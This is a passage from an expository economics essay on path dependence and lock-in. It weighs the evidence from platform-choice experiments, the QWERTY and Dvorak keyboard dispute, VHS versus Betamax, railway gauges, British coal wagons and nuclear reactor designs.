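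The critique relies heavily on foresight, which people often lack when they choose. Puffert notes that the cases cited by believers in path dependence typically involve imperfect foresight, which often leaves nobody able to apply a remedy. Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics, had already written in his foreword to Arthur's collected papers that the theory applies where people form their expectations from limited information. Puffert therefore concedes that most of the well-known cases are not remediable. He thinks they still matter because a mistaken forecast can have permanent effects under path dependence, while a market without it reaches the same outcome whether or not anyone foresaw it.

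David gives the example of the engineers who designed IBM's personal computer. They were rushing to get a machine into production and did not consider how much memory somebody would need to run a word processor, a spreadsheet and a modem at the same time. Their approach was reasonable given their job, but people who later built on the machine had to cope with the memory limit.

Such repairs can be expensive. David estimated that the world would spend $300 billion fixing the millennium bug, which arose because old programs stored years as two digits. McCloskey thought this was small compared with the world economy. David replied that by her standard nothing people can achieve within a generation would count as significant.

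David's point about accounting is more useful. Each repair to old software looks like a sensible investment because the firm already has the software and replacing it would cost more. Economists who take the existing situation as given at each step will therefore never record a mistake, however much people spend on repairs in total. David wants them to add up the repair costs along the whole path, and he warns that people are now creating more of these costs for future generations.

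David also complains that Liebowitz and Margolis borrowed Williamson's idea of remediability but left out his distinction between remedies that private parties can arrange and remedies that need the state. If private bargaining fails, public action may still be feasible, though it may cost more than it is worth. David would have governments try to delay commitments that are hard to reverse, rather than pick winners. He would have the delay last only as long as the information gained is worth the wait.

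### Users who do not exist yet

Liebowitz and Margolis list reasons that other economists give for market failure, including that "some of the affected parties are not yet born". They respond to the list as a whole, mainly by arguing that people who stand to lose from a bad choice will look for a better arrangement. This reply is weak for people not yet born, because they cannot look for one.

In Arthur's table, later adopters of B would gain far more than the 63 it costs to get B started, but any who do not exist yet cannot pay now or promise to pay later. The economist Tom Bozzo (2009), writing about the experiments described below, calls this a possible missing market, in which future adopters would pay early users to choose the efficient technology. Somebody alive at the time has to advance the money and collect it from the later users when they arrive.

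An owner can sometimes do this even over several generations. A landowner who will die before a town fills up can still sell the land for more today if buyers expect high rents, so future tenants' expected gains affect what the owner does now. But this works only for gains that somebody can charge for, and only while the right to charge lasts. A patent typically lasts about twenty years. If only thirty of the hundred adopters arrive before B's patent expires, the owner would spend 63 and get back less than 14, so it would not start, although B would be worth 390 more than A to the hundred adopters in total.

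An owner also has little reason to prevent harm it will never have to pay for. If A leaves people a century from now with an expensive clean-up, hardly anyone today owns something that would be worth more if they were spared it.

A government can come closer to charging people who do not exist yet by borrowing money for a subsidy and leaving later taxpayers to repay the debt. But it cannot ask those taxpayers whether they want B, and it may be wrong about what they will want.

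### Testing lock-in in the laboratory

In real markets, it is rarely beyond dispute which technology was better, but in a laboratory the experimenter can decide that in advance. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) had groups of four choose repeatedly between two platforms. Each group was like two buyers and two sellers choosing between two marketplaces, and everyone wanted to be where the other type was. In one version, each player got 9 per round after fees if all four used the better platform, 7 if all four used the worse one, and 1 if alone on either. Four players on the worse platform were therefore locked in by the usual definition, since each would lose by switching alone even though all would gain by switching together.

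According to a description of the study by HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, eighty participants played games of fifteen rounds. In most games, only the worse platform was available for the first third. The better one always took over once it appeared. When it charged the higher fee, it needed four rounds to reach 90 per cent of the market. No group got stuck on the worse platform in any of the sixty games. *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concluded that the theory of bad lock-in "probably should be laid to rest", except perhaps for languages.

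That was premature. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 students in Norway, using the original software and nearly the same instructions. The 48 students who played the original game behaved much as Hossain and Morgan's participants had. For the other 60, Heggedal and Helland raised one payoff in each version of the game. It went to a player who was on the worse platform with both players of the other type while the player's own rival was on the better platform. That player is like the only seller in a market with two buyers. In the version described above, the payoff rose from 8 to 19.

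In the last ten rounds of the final game, the better platform's average share was 36 per cent with the higher payoff and 97 per cent without it. Under standard theory, the higher payoff should have made no difference. A player in that position was already making the best available choice, and the situation could not last because the absent rival would do better by joining.

Risk can deter people from choosing the better platform when they are unsure what others will do. *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) found that markets moved to the more efficient platform when the two differed mainly in quality. Heggedal and Helland point out that when the better platform in that study was also the riskier one, its share stayed at around 50 to 60 per cent. But risk alone doesn't explain the results of their own experiment, in which groups failed to coordinate even when the better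 platform was also the safer choice. Their data fit the simpler explanation that people tend to repeat whatever has paid well before, so an occasional payoff of 19 kept attracting players to the worse platform.

They also found that a head start mattered. With the higher payoff, the better platform's final share averaged 51 per cent when it was available first and 24 per cent when the worse one was. In the original game, the corresponding shares were 99 and 93 per cent. Each average comes from only four or five groups, but both differences were statistically significant.

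Even so, Heggedal and Helland's experiments did not produce lock-in. In the final game with the higher payoff, 27 per cent of players changed platform from one round to the next, compared with 4 per cent in the original game, and groups almost never settled on the worse platform. They showed that people can fail to agree on the better option without getting stuck on the worse one.

Bozzo objects that Hossain and Morgan's game was a poor test of Arthur's theory, and he is right that it leaves out the two things that drive Arthur's model. The platforms do not improve with use, so a long spell on the worse one gives it no further advantage. The same four players also choose together in every round, so nobody arrives early or late. But Bozzo is wrong to accept that the game has only one equilibrium, because if all four players were on the worse platform, none would have a reason to move alone.

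Players also lost little by changing platform. A player who was the only one to leave the worse platform got 1 instead of 7 for that round. If the others followed in the next round, the player got 2 more per round than before, which made up the loss of 6 in three rounds. A firm that would have to buy new machines and retrain its staff cannot try out the alternative so easily.

Field experiments can involve more people than laboratory ones. In *Promoting Platform Takeoff and Self-Fulfilling Expectations*, Boudreau (2021) invited 16,349 people to a new platform and randomly varied the statements in the invitations to test whether the platform's early growth depended on how large people expected it to become. But these people, like the students in the laboratory, were choosing for themselves. The laboratory results are good evidence that a head start alone does not necessarily trap a few well-informed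 people who can switch in every round, but very weak evidence about people who inherit a technology and have to pay to replace it.

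## What do the QWERTY and VHS disputes show?

Most people who learn to type today use a keyboard layout from the 1870s, and economists have argued for decades about whether it is a bad one. David wrote that competition drove the typewriter industry into "standardization on the wrong system". This implies both that early events settled the layout and that it was worse than another. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the second. The other standard example is the contest between the VHS and Betamax videotape formats, but there is hardly any evidence that the worse product won.

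### How QWERTY won

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, spent the years after 1867 trying to build a usable typewriter. Each letter sat at the end of a metal arm, or typebar, which swung up and struck the paper from below, where the typist could not see it. If a typebar stuck near the paper, every later keystroke printed the same letter again, and the typist found out only by lifting the carriage. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce these jams. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and made the last adjustments.

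The machine cost $125 and sold poorly at first. David estimates that there were only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States at the start of the 1880s, when rival designs began to multiply. Some rivals, such as the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, had no typebars to jam. They used a layout called Ideal, which put the letters DHIATENSOR in one row because those ten letters can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

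By the mid-1890s the industry was nonetheless moving to QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and, he says, was taught from the start on Remington's QWERTY layout. As more typists trained on QWERTY, more offices bought QWERTY machines, which in turn led more typists to learn it. QWERTY's lead was very small when this began, but David thinks it may have been enough once people expected QWERTY to win.

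In a popular version of the story, a single typing contest settled the matter in QWERTY's favour. Frank McGurrin, a court stenographer who had memorised the Remington keyboard, won it in Cincinnati in July 1888 against a man who hunted for each key on a rival machine, the Caligraph. Liebowitz and Margolis found many other contests in old newspapers and describe them in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). McGurrin won in New York that August with 95.8 words a minute, but the runner-up typed 95.2. The following February, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, and a colleague typed 129 blindfolded on the same make.

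These speeds come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the layouts. But they show that McGurrin was not the only touch typist, and they weaken David's claim that touch typing was adapted to QWERTY from the beginning.

David's case depends much more on who taught typing than on the contest. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, and note that manufacturers still ran placement services for typists in 1923. But Puffert points out that they present no evidence that manufacturers offered such training when touch typing was new. He thinks the dispute over QWERTY's early success depends largely on how much teaching was done by manufacturers and how much by independent schools, which neither side has established.

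### The evidence for Dvorak's layout

August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a rival layout in 1936. It put all the vowels and the most common consonants in the middle row to reduce finger movement. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as evidence that it was better. According to the experiments, the speed that typists gained repaid the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work.

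Many authors had cited the Navy's report, but Liebowitz and Margolis could not find it in any of the large libraries they tried and got a copy from Dvorak International. The report describes 14 Navy typists who retrained on Dvorak keyboards for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent. Another 18 typists, who had further training on QWERTY, started at 29 words a minute and improved by 28 per cent.

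This comparison has serious flaws. The report does not explain how the Navy chose either group, and it gives aptitude scores only for the Dvorak group. Those 14 typists had above-average dexterity but typed well below the Navy's standard, so they might have improved quickly on any keyboard. The report also uses different measures of improvement for the two groups. It compares the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but for the QWERTY group it compares the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hides some of the improvement.

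Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Correcting for it would raise that gain from about 8 words a minute to less than 16, while the Dvorak group gained 24. The measurement therefore explains only part of the difference, though the mismatch between the groups could explain the rest. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who ran the experiment, also owned the patent, which further weakens the evidence.

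In the mid-1950s the US government considered adopting Dvorak's layout, and its General Services Administration commissioned a new test from Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to get back to their old speeds. Strong then gave them further training while ten QWERTY typists of similar skill practised on their own layout. The QWERTY group improved faster, so he advised the government to spend its money on more QWERTY training.

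Dvorak's supporters say that Strong held a grudge against Dvorak and had publicly opposed new layouts before the study began. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports the accusation without giving evidence for it. Even if Strong was fair, his study covered only 20 people, all of whom had learned QWERTY first. It was a sensible test of whether an office should retrain its typists, but it could not show which layout a beginner should learn.

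Later studies also found that retraining is slow. After about 100 hours on Dvorak, six typists at Western Electric in 1973 were 2.6 per cent faster than they had been on QWERTY, while typists at Oregon State University in 1978 had reached up to 97.6 per cent of their QWERTY speed. Neither study had a comparison group that practised on QWERTY. In an experiment reported in the 2009 paper *Analysis of Alternative Keyboards Using Learning Curves*, sixteen people repeatedly typed the same short passage. They took an average of 40 seconds with QWERTY and 181 seconds on their fifth attempt with Dvorak.

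### How much faster is Dvorak?

In *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, Norman and Fisher (1981) avoided the problem of old habits by simulating an expert typist on a computer. They found that Dvorak was only about 5 per cent faster than QWERTY, and that some alphabetical layouts came within 2 per cent of QWERTY's speed. They concluded that switching to Dvorak was not worthwhile for experts. According to Puffert, Norman later put the advantage of Dvorak and other alternatives at about 10 per cent.

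Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, conclude that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. The ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak ahead by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent, which they regard as no clear advantage. The economist Neil Kay (2011) disagrees in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, arguing that an advantage of this size should normally be enough for the better product to beat its rival unless something blocks it.

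Whether a 5 per cent gain in speed is worth the retraining depends on how much a person types. Suppose that retraining takes a typist 100 hours of working time and makes them 5 per cent faster. Every 100 hours of typing then produces 5 hours' worth of extra output, so the typist makes up the lost time after 2,000 hours of typing. That is about a year for somebody who types all day, but eight years for somebody who types for an hour each working day. With a 2 per cent gain it would take 5,000 hours, and with a 10 per cent gain 1,000.

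On these figures, a typing pool might well have considered switching to Dvorak, but in Strong's study typists improved more when they spent the same 100 hours practicing on QWERTY. Beginners have nothing to unlearn, so even a small advantage would be worth having, provided that the keyboards at their schools and workplaces also used Dvorak.

The lack of better evidence may count against the market. The economist Brad DeLong argued in 2005 that an efficient way of setting standards would have revealed which layout was best after more than a century. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right that nobody knows, he wrote, the market has failed to produce important information. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that QWERTY is worse. A keyboard maker that paid for a large and careful trial would have to share the benefit with every other maker and typist, so none had much reason to pay for one.

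### QWERTY suited its first machine

Sholes cared a good deal about typing speed, and his QWERTY layout prevented jams without requiring slow typing, although people often say he designed it to slow typists down. The typebars on his machine hung in a ring, and neighbouring ones were the most likely to jam if a typist struck them in quick succession. There were 44 typebars and 26 letters, and the links between keys and typebars left some letters side by side. Kay found that those neighbours were nearly always letters that seldom follow each other in English.

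On a Remington of 1896, for example, the neighbouring letters ran QAZSXDCFVGBHNJMK. H and N are both common, but they rarely occur together outside names such as John. A sits between Q and Z, which are rarely typed just before or after it.

Kay tested the idea by counting how often a text used neighbouring typebars one after the other. Galbraith and Kay (2025) report in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that this happened 146 times with QWERTY in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, or about once every thousand words in a book of about 145,000, and would have happened 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay repeated the test with Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* and the 1896 machine, and got 158 for QWERTY, 5,099 for Dvorak and 9,649 for an alphabetical layout.

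The figure for the alphabetical layout is more informative than the one for Dvorak. Dvorak designed his keyboard some sixty years later for different machines, so it is not a flaw in his design that it would have jammed this one. Sholes, however, started with an alphabetical layout, and he would presumably have noticed the trouble caused by O and W hanging next to each other, which accounts for almost half of that layout's 9,649 risky pairs.

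Sholes also continued to use the same rule. Kay shows in *QWERTY and the search for optimality* that two of Sholes's later patents, when combined, describe a typewriter that would have kept troublesome letters apart even better than the Remington did. Galbraith and Kay think that Sholes and his business partner James Densmore kept the rule as a trade secret. They read some 600 of the partners' letters and other papers and found almost nothing about why the keys were where they were, which is only weak evidence of a secret. The counts are still strong evidence that the layout was designed.

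### What is left of David's claim?

Kay has drawn opposite conclusions from much the same finding. In 2011 he wrote that his results strongly supported David and Arthur, because QWERTY was a near-optimal solution to a serious but temporary problem. By 2013 he argued that such a deliberate design could hardly be an accident of history, and in 2025 he and Galbraith denied that QWERTY was a case of path dependence.

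His earlier reading is the better one. David had already said that Sholes arranged the keys to reduce jams. The accident in David's account came later, when typists happened to learn touch typing on Remington's machines. Typewriters that printed where the typist could see went on sale in the mid-1890s and soon dominated the market, and Remington stopped making the old kind in 1915. Which letters were next to each other mattered much less on the new machines, but the layout stayed. An arrangement is path-dependent if it outlasts the problem it solved because people have already learned it, even if it was a clever solution originally.

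Galbraith and Kay reply that anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard with free software, yet hardly anybody does. But the software only makes the keyboard easier to change. People would still have to relearn how to type, and they would still find QWERTY on everyone else's keyboard.

A more serious objection is that QWERTY might have survived on merit. Typing tends to be faster when successive letters fall to different hands. Galbraith and Kay find that four of the five most common three-letter sequences in English alternate between hands on QWERTY, including THE and AND, which do not alternate fully on Dvorak. However, they looked at only five sequences and ten pairs of letters, and some very common pairs, such as ER, ON and IN, alternate on Dvorak but not on QWERTY. Their count is a good reason to doubt that QWERTY is a terrible layout, but it is too small to overturn the ergonomic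 estimates.

Arthur answered Kay in a 2013 comment. *In the Church of Path Dependence* (2013), a blog post hostile to Arthur and David, quotes Arthur as saying that the right question is "whether economic markets can lock in to inferior outcomes". He thought QWERTY had become a rallying point for that larger issue. He is right that one keyboard cannot settle a general question, and his model does not depend on it. But economists had used QWERTY for nearly thirty years to persuade readers that such outcomes happen in practice, so the evidence is weaker now that QWERTY is no longer a clear case of a bad standard.

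### Betamax against VHS

Several companies had failed to sell home video recorders before Sony launched Betamax in April 1975. One was Matsushita, which blamed its machine's failure on tapes that lasted only half an hour. Sony wanted a common standard and had offered Betamax to Matsushita and its subsidiary JVC before the launch. The talks lasted more than a year. In April 1976 the three companies compared their machines side by side, and one of Sony's representatives called JVC's VHS recorder a copy of Betamax.

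Liebowitz and Margolis recount that Betamax and VHS were very similar and differed mainly in cassette size. Sony made its cassette as small as a paperback, which limited recordings to an hour. JVC chose a larger one that held two hours, enough for most films. The companies could not agree on a single format, so each went ahead with its own.

In the United States, Sony let the television maker Zenith sell Betamax machines under its own name. Matsushita approached another television maker, RCA, which had said publicly that a home recorder needed to run for two hours. By the time they met, Sony had announced a two-hour Betamax, so RCA asked for a machine that could record a whole football game, about three hours. Six weeks later Matsushita had one that ran for four hours. RCA put it on sale in the summer of 1977 for $1,000, and Zenith cut its price to $996, but within months VHS was outselling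 Betamax in America. By mid-1979 VHS was ahead by more than two to one. Betamax's share of the world market had fallen to 12 per cent by 1983, and a year later every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

Arthur attributed VHS's win over Betamax to film rental. Shops stocked more films in whichever format was more common, and new buyers chose the format with more films to rent. He added, tentatively, that if Betamax had the better picture, as many people believed, the market had chosen the worse product.

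Michael Cusumano and his co-authors looked more closely at the history in 1992. According to Puffert's summary, they found that film rental did work as Arthur described, but took off only after VHS already had a strong lead. Rental can therefore explain why Sony eventually gave up on Betamax, but not how VHS got ahead. They traced the early lead to three decisions: JVC shared its format with several large competitors, the VHS group quickly built a lot of manufacturing capacity, and JVC chose the longer tape. Manufacturers and distributors then backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so.

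Liebowitz and Margolis think that playing time was decisive, since the two sides matched each other's prices and most of each other's improvements. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but Betamax still lost once buyers could get a longer tape. That is good evidence that a head start does not always produce lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis add that VHS also won in Europe and Japan, but this is only limited evidence that its victory was not luck. Three coin tosses all come out the same way one time in four, and the three markets were not even independent, because the same Japanese companies supplied them all.

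Playing time also explains the start of the competition better than its end. By the early 1980s Betamax could record for five hours and VHS for eight. Few people can have needed more than five, and Liebowitz and Margolis themselves write that there might have been no great harm if the market had stayed with Betamax. Yet manufacturers kept abandoning Betamax, as one would expect if they and buyers were by then choosing the format with the larger network.

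Liebowitz later replied that the larger cassette was a permanent advantage, because the tape could run faster for any given playing time and so produce a better picture. That is true in principle, but the difference must have been small. *Consumer Reports* preferred the VHS picture in two of its reviews and the Betamax picture in one, and found no difference in another. Sales figures alone cannot show how much of VHS's later growth came from the larger cassette and how much from the format's popularity, since both helped VHS.

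### The verdict on each case

History very probably mattered for the keyboard. If Sholes's machine had not jammed, he would have had no reason to arrange the letters as he did, and it is hard to believe that so many later designers would have arrived at the same layout independently. It is still uncertain how QWERTY beat the other keyboards of the 1890s, because there is little evidence about who taught typing.

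QWERTY is probably 2 to 10 per cent worse than Dvorak for skilled touch typists, and the difference hardly matters for people who type slowly. But this doesn't show that the industry chose wrongly in the 1890s, when Dvorak's layout did not exist. The relevant alternative then was a layout like Ideal. David's paper cites no trial of Ideal against QWERTY, so his phrase "wrong system" goes beyond his evidence.

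Most people who already knew QWERTY would not have gained enough from switching to justify the retraining. Some full-time typists might have, if the higher estimates are right and Strong's result was unusual. Nobody has shown that a general changeover would have been worth its cost, so QWERTY is not an established case of remediable inefficiency.

With videotape, history mattered in a more limited way. VHS first pulled ahead because it offered something buyers wanted, and its growing popularity then helped it defeat Betamax, which had almost caught up. A different decision by Sony about the size of its cassette, or an agreement in 1976, could easily have led to a different winning format, but this would probably have made little difference to users.

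There is no good evidence that VHS was worse for home users, and it was better on playing time. Switching to Betamax after VHS had won would have meant replacing recorders and tapes to get nearly the same picture, years before discs replaced both formats.

Neither case supports the claim that markets often get stuck with much worse technologies, or shows that lock-in usually does little harm. Economists picked these examples because readers already knew them, and the harm done by a slightly awkward keyboard is a poor guide to the harm a bad choice of railway or reactor might do.

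## Which technologies stayed inefficient for decades, and why?

British coal wagons are the best evidence that an inefficient technology can last for decades at a high cost. Railway gauge is better documented, but most of the loss came from having several gauges at once, and the gauge that became standard was only slightly worse than the alternatives. For nuclear reactors and pest control, economists have a plausible account of how one technology got ahead, but much weaker evidence that a rival would have been better.

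### Railway gauge

George Stephenson used his tramway gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, adding only half an inch to give the wheels more room. Puffert (2001) notes in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* that a rival team had bid for the contract with a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. Engineers in much of Europe and North America took the new line as their model, so if the rivals had won, the world's most common gauge would probably be wider today. The engineers who favour a broader gauge think it would bring only a small gain.

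American engineers copied Stephenson's gauge loosely. In 1832 New York's railroad commissioners advised laying rails "about five feet" apart, and by then builders had introduced four gauges within 3½ inches of one another. An Ohio company bought a locomotive left over from a cancelled order, reportedly for its whistle, and built its track to fit. Connecting lines adopted the same gauge, 4 feet 10 inches, and it spread across most of the state. Puffert (2000), in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, counts nine regions with different prevailing gauges by the 1860s. From an average point on the network, a train could reach only about 18 per cent of the continent's track without meeting a different gauge.

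Arthur's model ends with a single winner because his adopters care about everyone else's choice. A railway benefits mostly from matching the lines it connects to, so regional standards can survive side by side. Puffert simulated this with 256 railway lines on a square grid. In one run, 176 lines ended up with the broad gauge and 80 with the narrow. He then shifted the lines' preferences by one part in ten thousand, just enough to give one line the narrow gauge instead of the broad. That line now linked two narrow-gauge networks instead of two broad-gauge ones, and eventually all 256 lines used the narrow gauge.

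In the 1850s, through freight lost a full day where two track gauges met, while workers moved it from one train to another. Later, railways lifted each car off its wheels and lowered it onto a different set. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) reports that one southern railway, the Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific, spent about $33,000 directly on breaks of gauge in 1885, a fifth of its net income. Converting its gauge cost about 1.6 times as much, so the railway could recover the money in under two years even if it gained no new traffic.

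But a Southern railway could not get this saving by converting alone. One on the northern edge of the South would only move the break in gauge to the other end of its line. One in the interior would create a second break, because its neighbours on both sides would still have the old gauge.

The southern railways solved this problem through a cartel that fixed their freight rates. Its members agreed to convert together. Starting early on 31 May 1886, their workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track in about 36 hours. Gross puts the cost at $1.2 million or more, while Puffert's estimate of $150 a mile implies nearly $2 million.

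Gross used the cartel's records to measure the effects on 52 routes from northern ports to southern cities. He compared rail freight with steamship freight, which had never had to cross a break of gauge. On the shortest quarter of the routes, the railways' share of traffic rose from 40 to 56 per cent. On the longest quarter, where a fixed delay at the border mattered less, it did not change significantly. But total freight grew no faster on short routes than on long ones, and the cartel did not cut its rates. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville and Nashville, the largest southern railway, had risen about 17 percentage points more than expected from the market's movements.

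The railways probably kept most of the gain, at least until 1890, when the records end. The breaks of gauge clearly affected how goods travelled, but there is no sign that they stopped many goods from being shipped.

Gross argues that the cartel made the conversion both possible and worthwhile. In his model, railways that compete on price have to pass their savings on to customers and so never recover the cost of converting. This may explain the conversion in the South, but railways elsewhere in North America converted without that cartel. The Pennsylvania Railroad leased three lines across Ohio and changed their gauge itself. Two other companies paid much of the cost of a third rail on the Canadian line between their own lines. The cartel, the leases and the payments for the third rail all let the companies that paid for a conversion keep some of the gains.

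Australia's state capitals were not all connected by a common railway gauge until the 1980s. In the early 1850s New South Wales persuaded Victoria and South Australia to adopt its gauge of 5 feet 3 inches, then hired a new chief engineer and switched to Stephenson's gauge. Victoria, which had already ordered equipment, asked the British government to intervene, but it refused. Fixing the mismatch would have cost at most £20,000 in 1853. The estimate rose to £2.4 million in 1897 and £12.1 million in 1913, mostly because there was much more track and equipment to change. The governments that owned the railways could not agree on how to divide the cost.

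The Netherlands and the German state of Baden gave up their unusual gauges in the 1850s, when their networks were small and rail traffic with their neighbours was already valuable. Spain, which did not convert then, traded little by rail with the rest of Europe until its network had grown large. Puffert cites an estimate that converting the Spanish network would cost $5 billion. At 4 per cent interest that is $200 million a year, so conversion would pay only if the breaks of gauge cost Spain more than that.

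Spain built its high-speed lines to the standard gauge, which connects them to France but not to the rest of its own network. In July 2026, de la Torre reported in *Europa quiere acabar con la particular excepción ibérica del tren español* that Spain had rejected European pressure to convert its Iberian-gauge lines. The following month, Noya (2026) described a common front between Spain and Portugal to keep the gauge in *Frente común de Portugal y España para mantener el ancho de vía*. Bustos (2026) reported in *Infraestruturas de Portugal opts to retain Iberian gauge* that Portugal's infrastructure manager then assessed two ways of converting and ruled out a change for now. Any later change would have to be coordinated with Spain. Both countries are still locked in to the Iberian gauge, though they may well be right to keep it.

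Puffert considers the loss from differing railway gauges in North America fairly small and blames poor foresight more than market failure. Yet in 1832 an anonymous writer in the *American Rail-road Journal* warned that the different gauges would cause "an infinitude of vexations, transfers and delays", and suggested that two or three large states could set a common width by law, which would have cost almost nothing at the time. So the knowledge existed, but the companies building local lines had little reason to act on it.

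### Britain's coal wagons

Before the Second World War, most British coal travelled in small open wagons. Collieries and coal merchants owned many of the wagons, and the railways pulled them. The economist Thorstein Veblen mocked these "silly little bobtailed carriages" in 1915. The alternative was larger, railway-controlled wagons with modern brakes and lubrication.

Owners kept buying new small wagons, so the age of the equipment cannot explain why small wagons lasted. According to Hansard (1927), private owners registered 6,258 new coal and coke wagons in 1926, of which 6,043 held 12 tons and only 215 held 20 tons. Sidings, loading equipment and unloading yards had all been built for small wagons, so a colliery that bought large ones might have had nowhere to send them.

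The economic historian Peter Scott made the main estimates of the loss. As Puffert reports them, modern wagons and the equipment to go with them would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent, and the investment would have earned society a return of about 24 per cent a year. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and they owned too few of those wagons to make that happen.

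The law added to the problem. Private ownership had suited both sides in the mid-nineteenth century, and Parliament had protected wagon owners from exploitation by the railways. By the 1920s, these protections required a railway to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. Scott (2001), in *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"*, concludes that having to pay compensation made wholesale replacement financially unattractive.

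An investment that is good for the country could be a bad one for a railway. Suppose new wagons and sidings cost 100 and save 24 a year, 16 for the railway and 8 for its customers. If the railway also has to pay 100 to the owners of the old wagons, it earns 16 on an outlay of 200, or 8 per cent. The country still earns 24 per cent, because the compensation only moves money from one party to another.

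The North Eastern Railway, by comparison, supplied its own coal wagons and built 20-ton ones from the early twentieth century, according to Steamindex's *Background factors*. The same page gives evidence that private owners neglected their wagons. In 1939 only 30 per cent of the private fleet dated from after 1918, compared with 67 per cent of the railways' own. Formerly private wagons later had to stop for repairs twice as often.

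Van Vleck's *Delivering Coal by Road and Rail in Britain* (1997) defends the small wagons. A small wagon could take a merchant's order close to the customer, which saved on expensive road haulage, so lower costs elsewhere may have offset higher railway costs. The North Eastern's example does not refute this, because its large wagons carried coal in bulk to ships. Scott's *Technical and Institutional Interrelatedness in British Rail Coal Haulage* (1998) replies that Van Vleck considerably underestimated the system's costs, and Scott later presented evidence that few coal users benefited from small deliveries.

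Much of the gap between Van Vleck's and Scott's estimates arises because they asked different questions. Van Vleck calculated what larger wagons would have saved under the existing laws and ownership, so her estimate is closer to what a railway manager could have achieved. Scott also included the savings from putting the railways in control, which he thought were large, so his estimate is the relevant one for judging whether Parliament should have changed the rules.

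Puffert thinks the case may meet Liebowitz and Margolis's test for remediable inefficiency, but he points out that Scott did not ask what it would have cost to change the rules. If Scott's figure for the return is right, every 100 spent on wagons would have saved 24 a year. Over thirty years, those savings are worth about 369 at 5 per cent interest, so Parliament could have spent up to 269 on the reform for each 100 of wagons before the gain disappeared.

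Later events suggest that reform would have been slower than this calculation implies. After Britain nationalised its collieries in 1947 and its railways in 1948, the state railway spent much of the next decade building 16-ton wagons, although Puffert writes that a remedy followed quickly. Trains of large hoppers that loaded and unloaded on the move arrived only in the mid-1960s, when the electricity industry built power stations to receive them. Planners expected 80 of these hoppers to replace up to 1,500 conventional wagons at one Scottish power station. Common ownership had ended the dispute over compensation, but the terminals at both ends of the line still had to be rebuilt.

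### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this design owed its lead to temporary circumstances. As Puffert summarises the argument, American engineers adapted the design from submarine reactors. The Cold War made it politically valuable to show that nuclear technology had peaceful uses, so light-water reactors went into civilian service before anyone knew which design was most efficient. After that, engineers knew more about light water than about its rivals, which made it the sensible choice for each new plant.

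The first part of this account is convincing, because a submarine needs a compact reactor and a power station doesn't, so there was no particular reason to expect one design to be best for both. Cowan also thought there were good scientific and engineering reasons to believe that other designs might have become better with equal development. This second claim is much harder to test, although several countries did develop alternatives.

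Britain and France began with gas-cooled reactors that used graphite to slow the neutrons. France switched to light water around 1970, and Britain chose it for the station it began building in the late 1980s. Canada developed reactors that use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and has run them successfully for decades. Fast reactors cooled by liquid sodium have a mixed record. Japan's Monju rarely operated and France's Superphénix closed early after long shutdowns, but Russia's BN-600 has produced power since 1980.

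None of these designs has proved clearly cheaper than light water. This is only weak evidence against Cowan's suspicion, because builders and operators have had far more practice with light water, from hundreds of reactors. France's decision to give up its own design is not evidence for or against Cowan's theory, because France may have been choosing the better technology or simply the one in which American firms had already invested most.

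American light-water plants became more expensive to build during the 1970s, although the industry was building many of them. Experience did improve their operation, and the same plants now run about 90 per cent of the time, compared with less than 60 per cent in the 1970s. But since so much practice did not make light-water plants cheaper to build, equal practice might not have made a rival design cheaper either.

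Newer projects may eventually provide better evidence. A Chinese power station with gas-cooled reactors began commercial operation in December 2023. In November 2025, Chinese researchers announced that they had turned thorium into uranium fuel in a small experimental molten-salt reactor. The following month, the US nuclear regulator finished its safety review of a sodium-cooled plant that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. These projects show that governments and investors can still back other designs, but a first plant provides little evidence of what later ones would cost.

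Most new orders are still for light-water reactors. Ontario's existing power reactors all use heavy water, but in 2025 the province approved a small light-water reactor that can use a type of fuel already common in other countries. This pattern is consistent with increasing returns that now work internationally, but also with light water simply being a good design. The reactor case is therefore a plausible example of path dependence, but the size of the loss is unknown and may be zero.

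### Pest control

Farmers can kill pests with chemicals or use integrated pest management, which relies partly on insects that eat the pests. Cowan and Gunby studied why a farmer who prefers integrated pest management may be unable to use it. Sprays drift from neighbouring fields and kill the helpful insects. Those insects also spread to neighbours who do not spray, so each method becomes more attractive where nearby farmers already use it.

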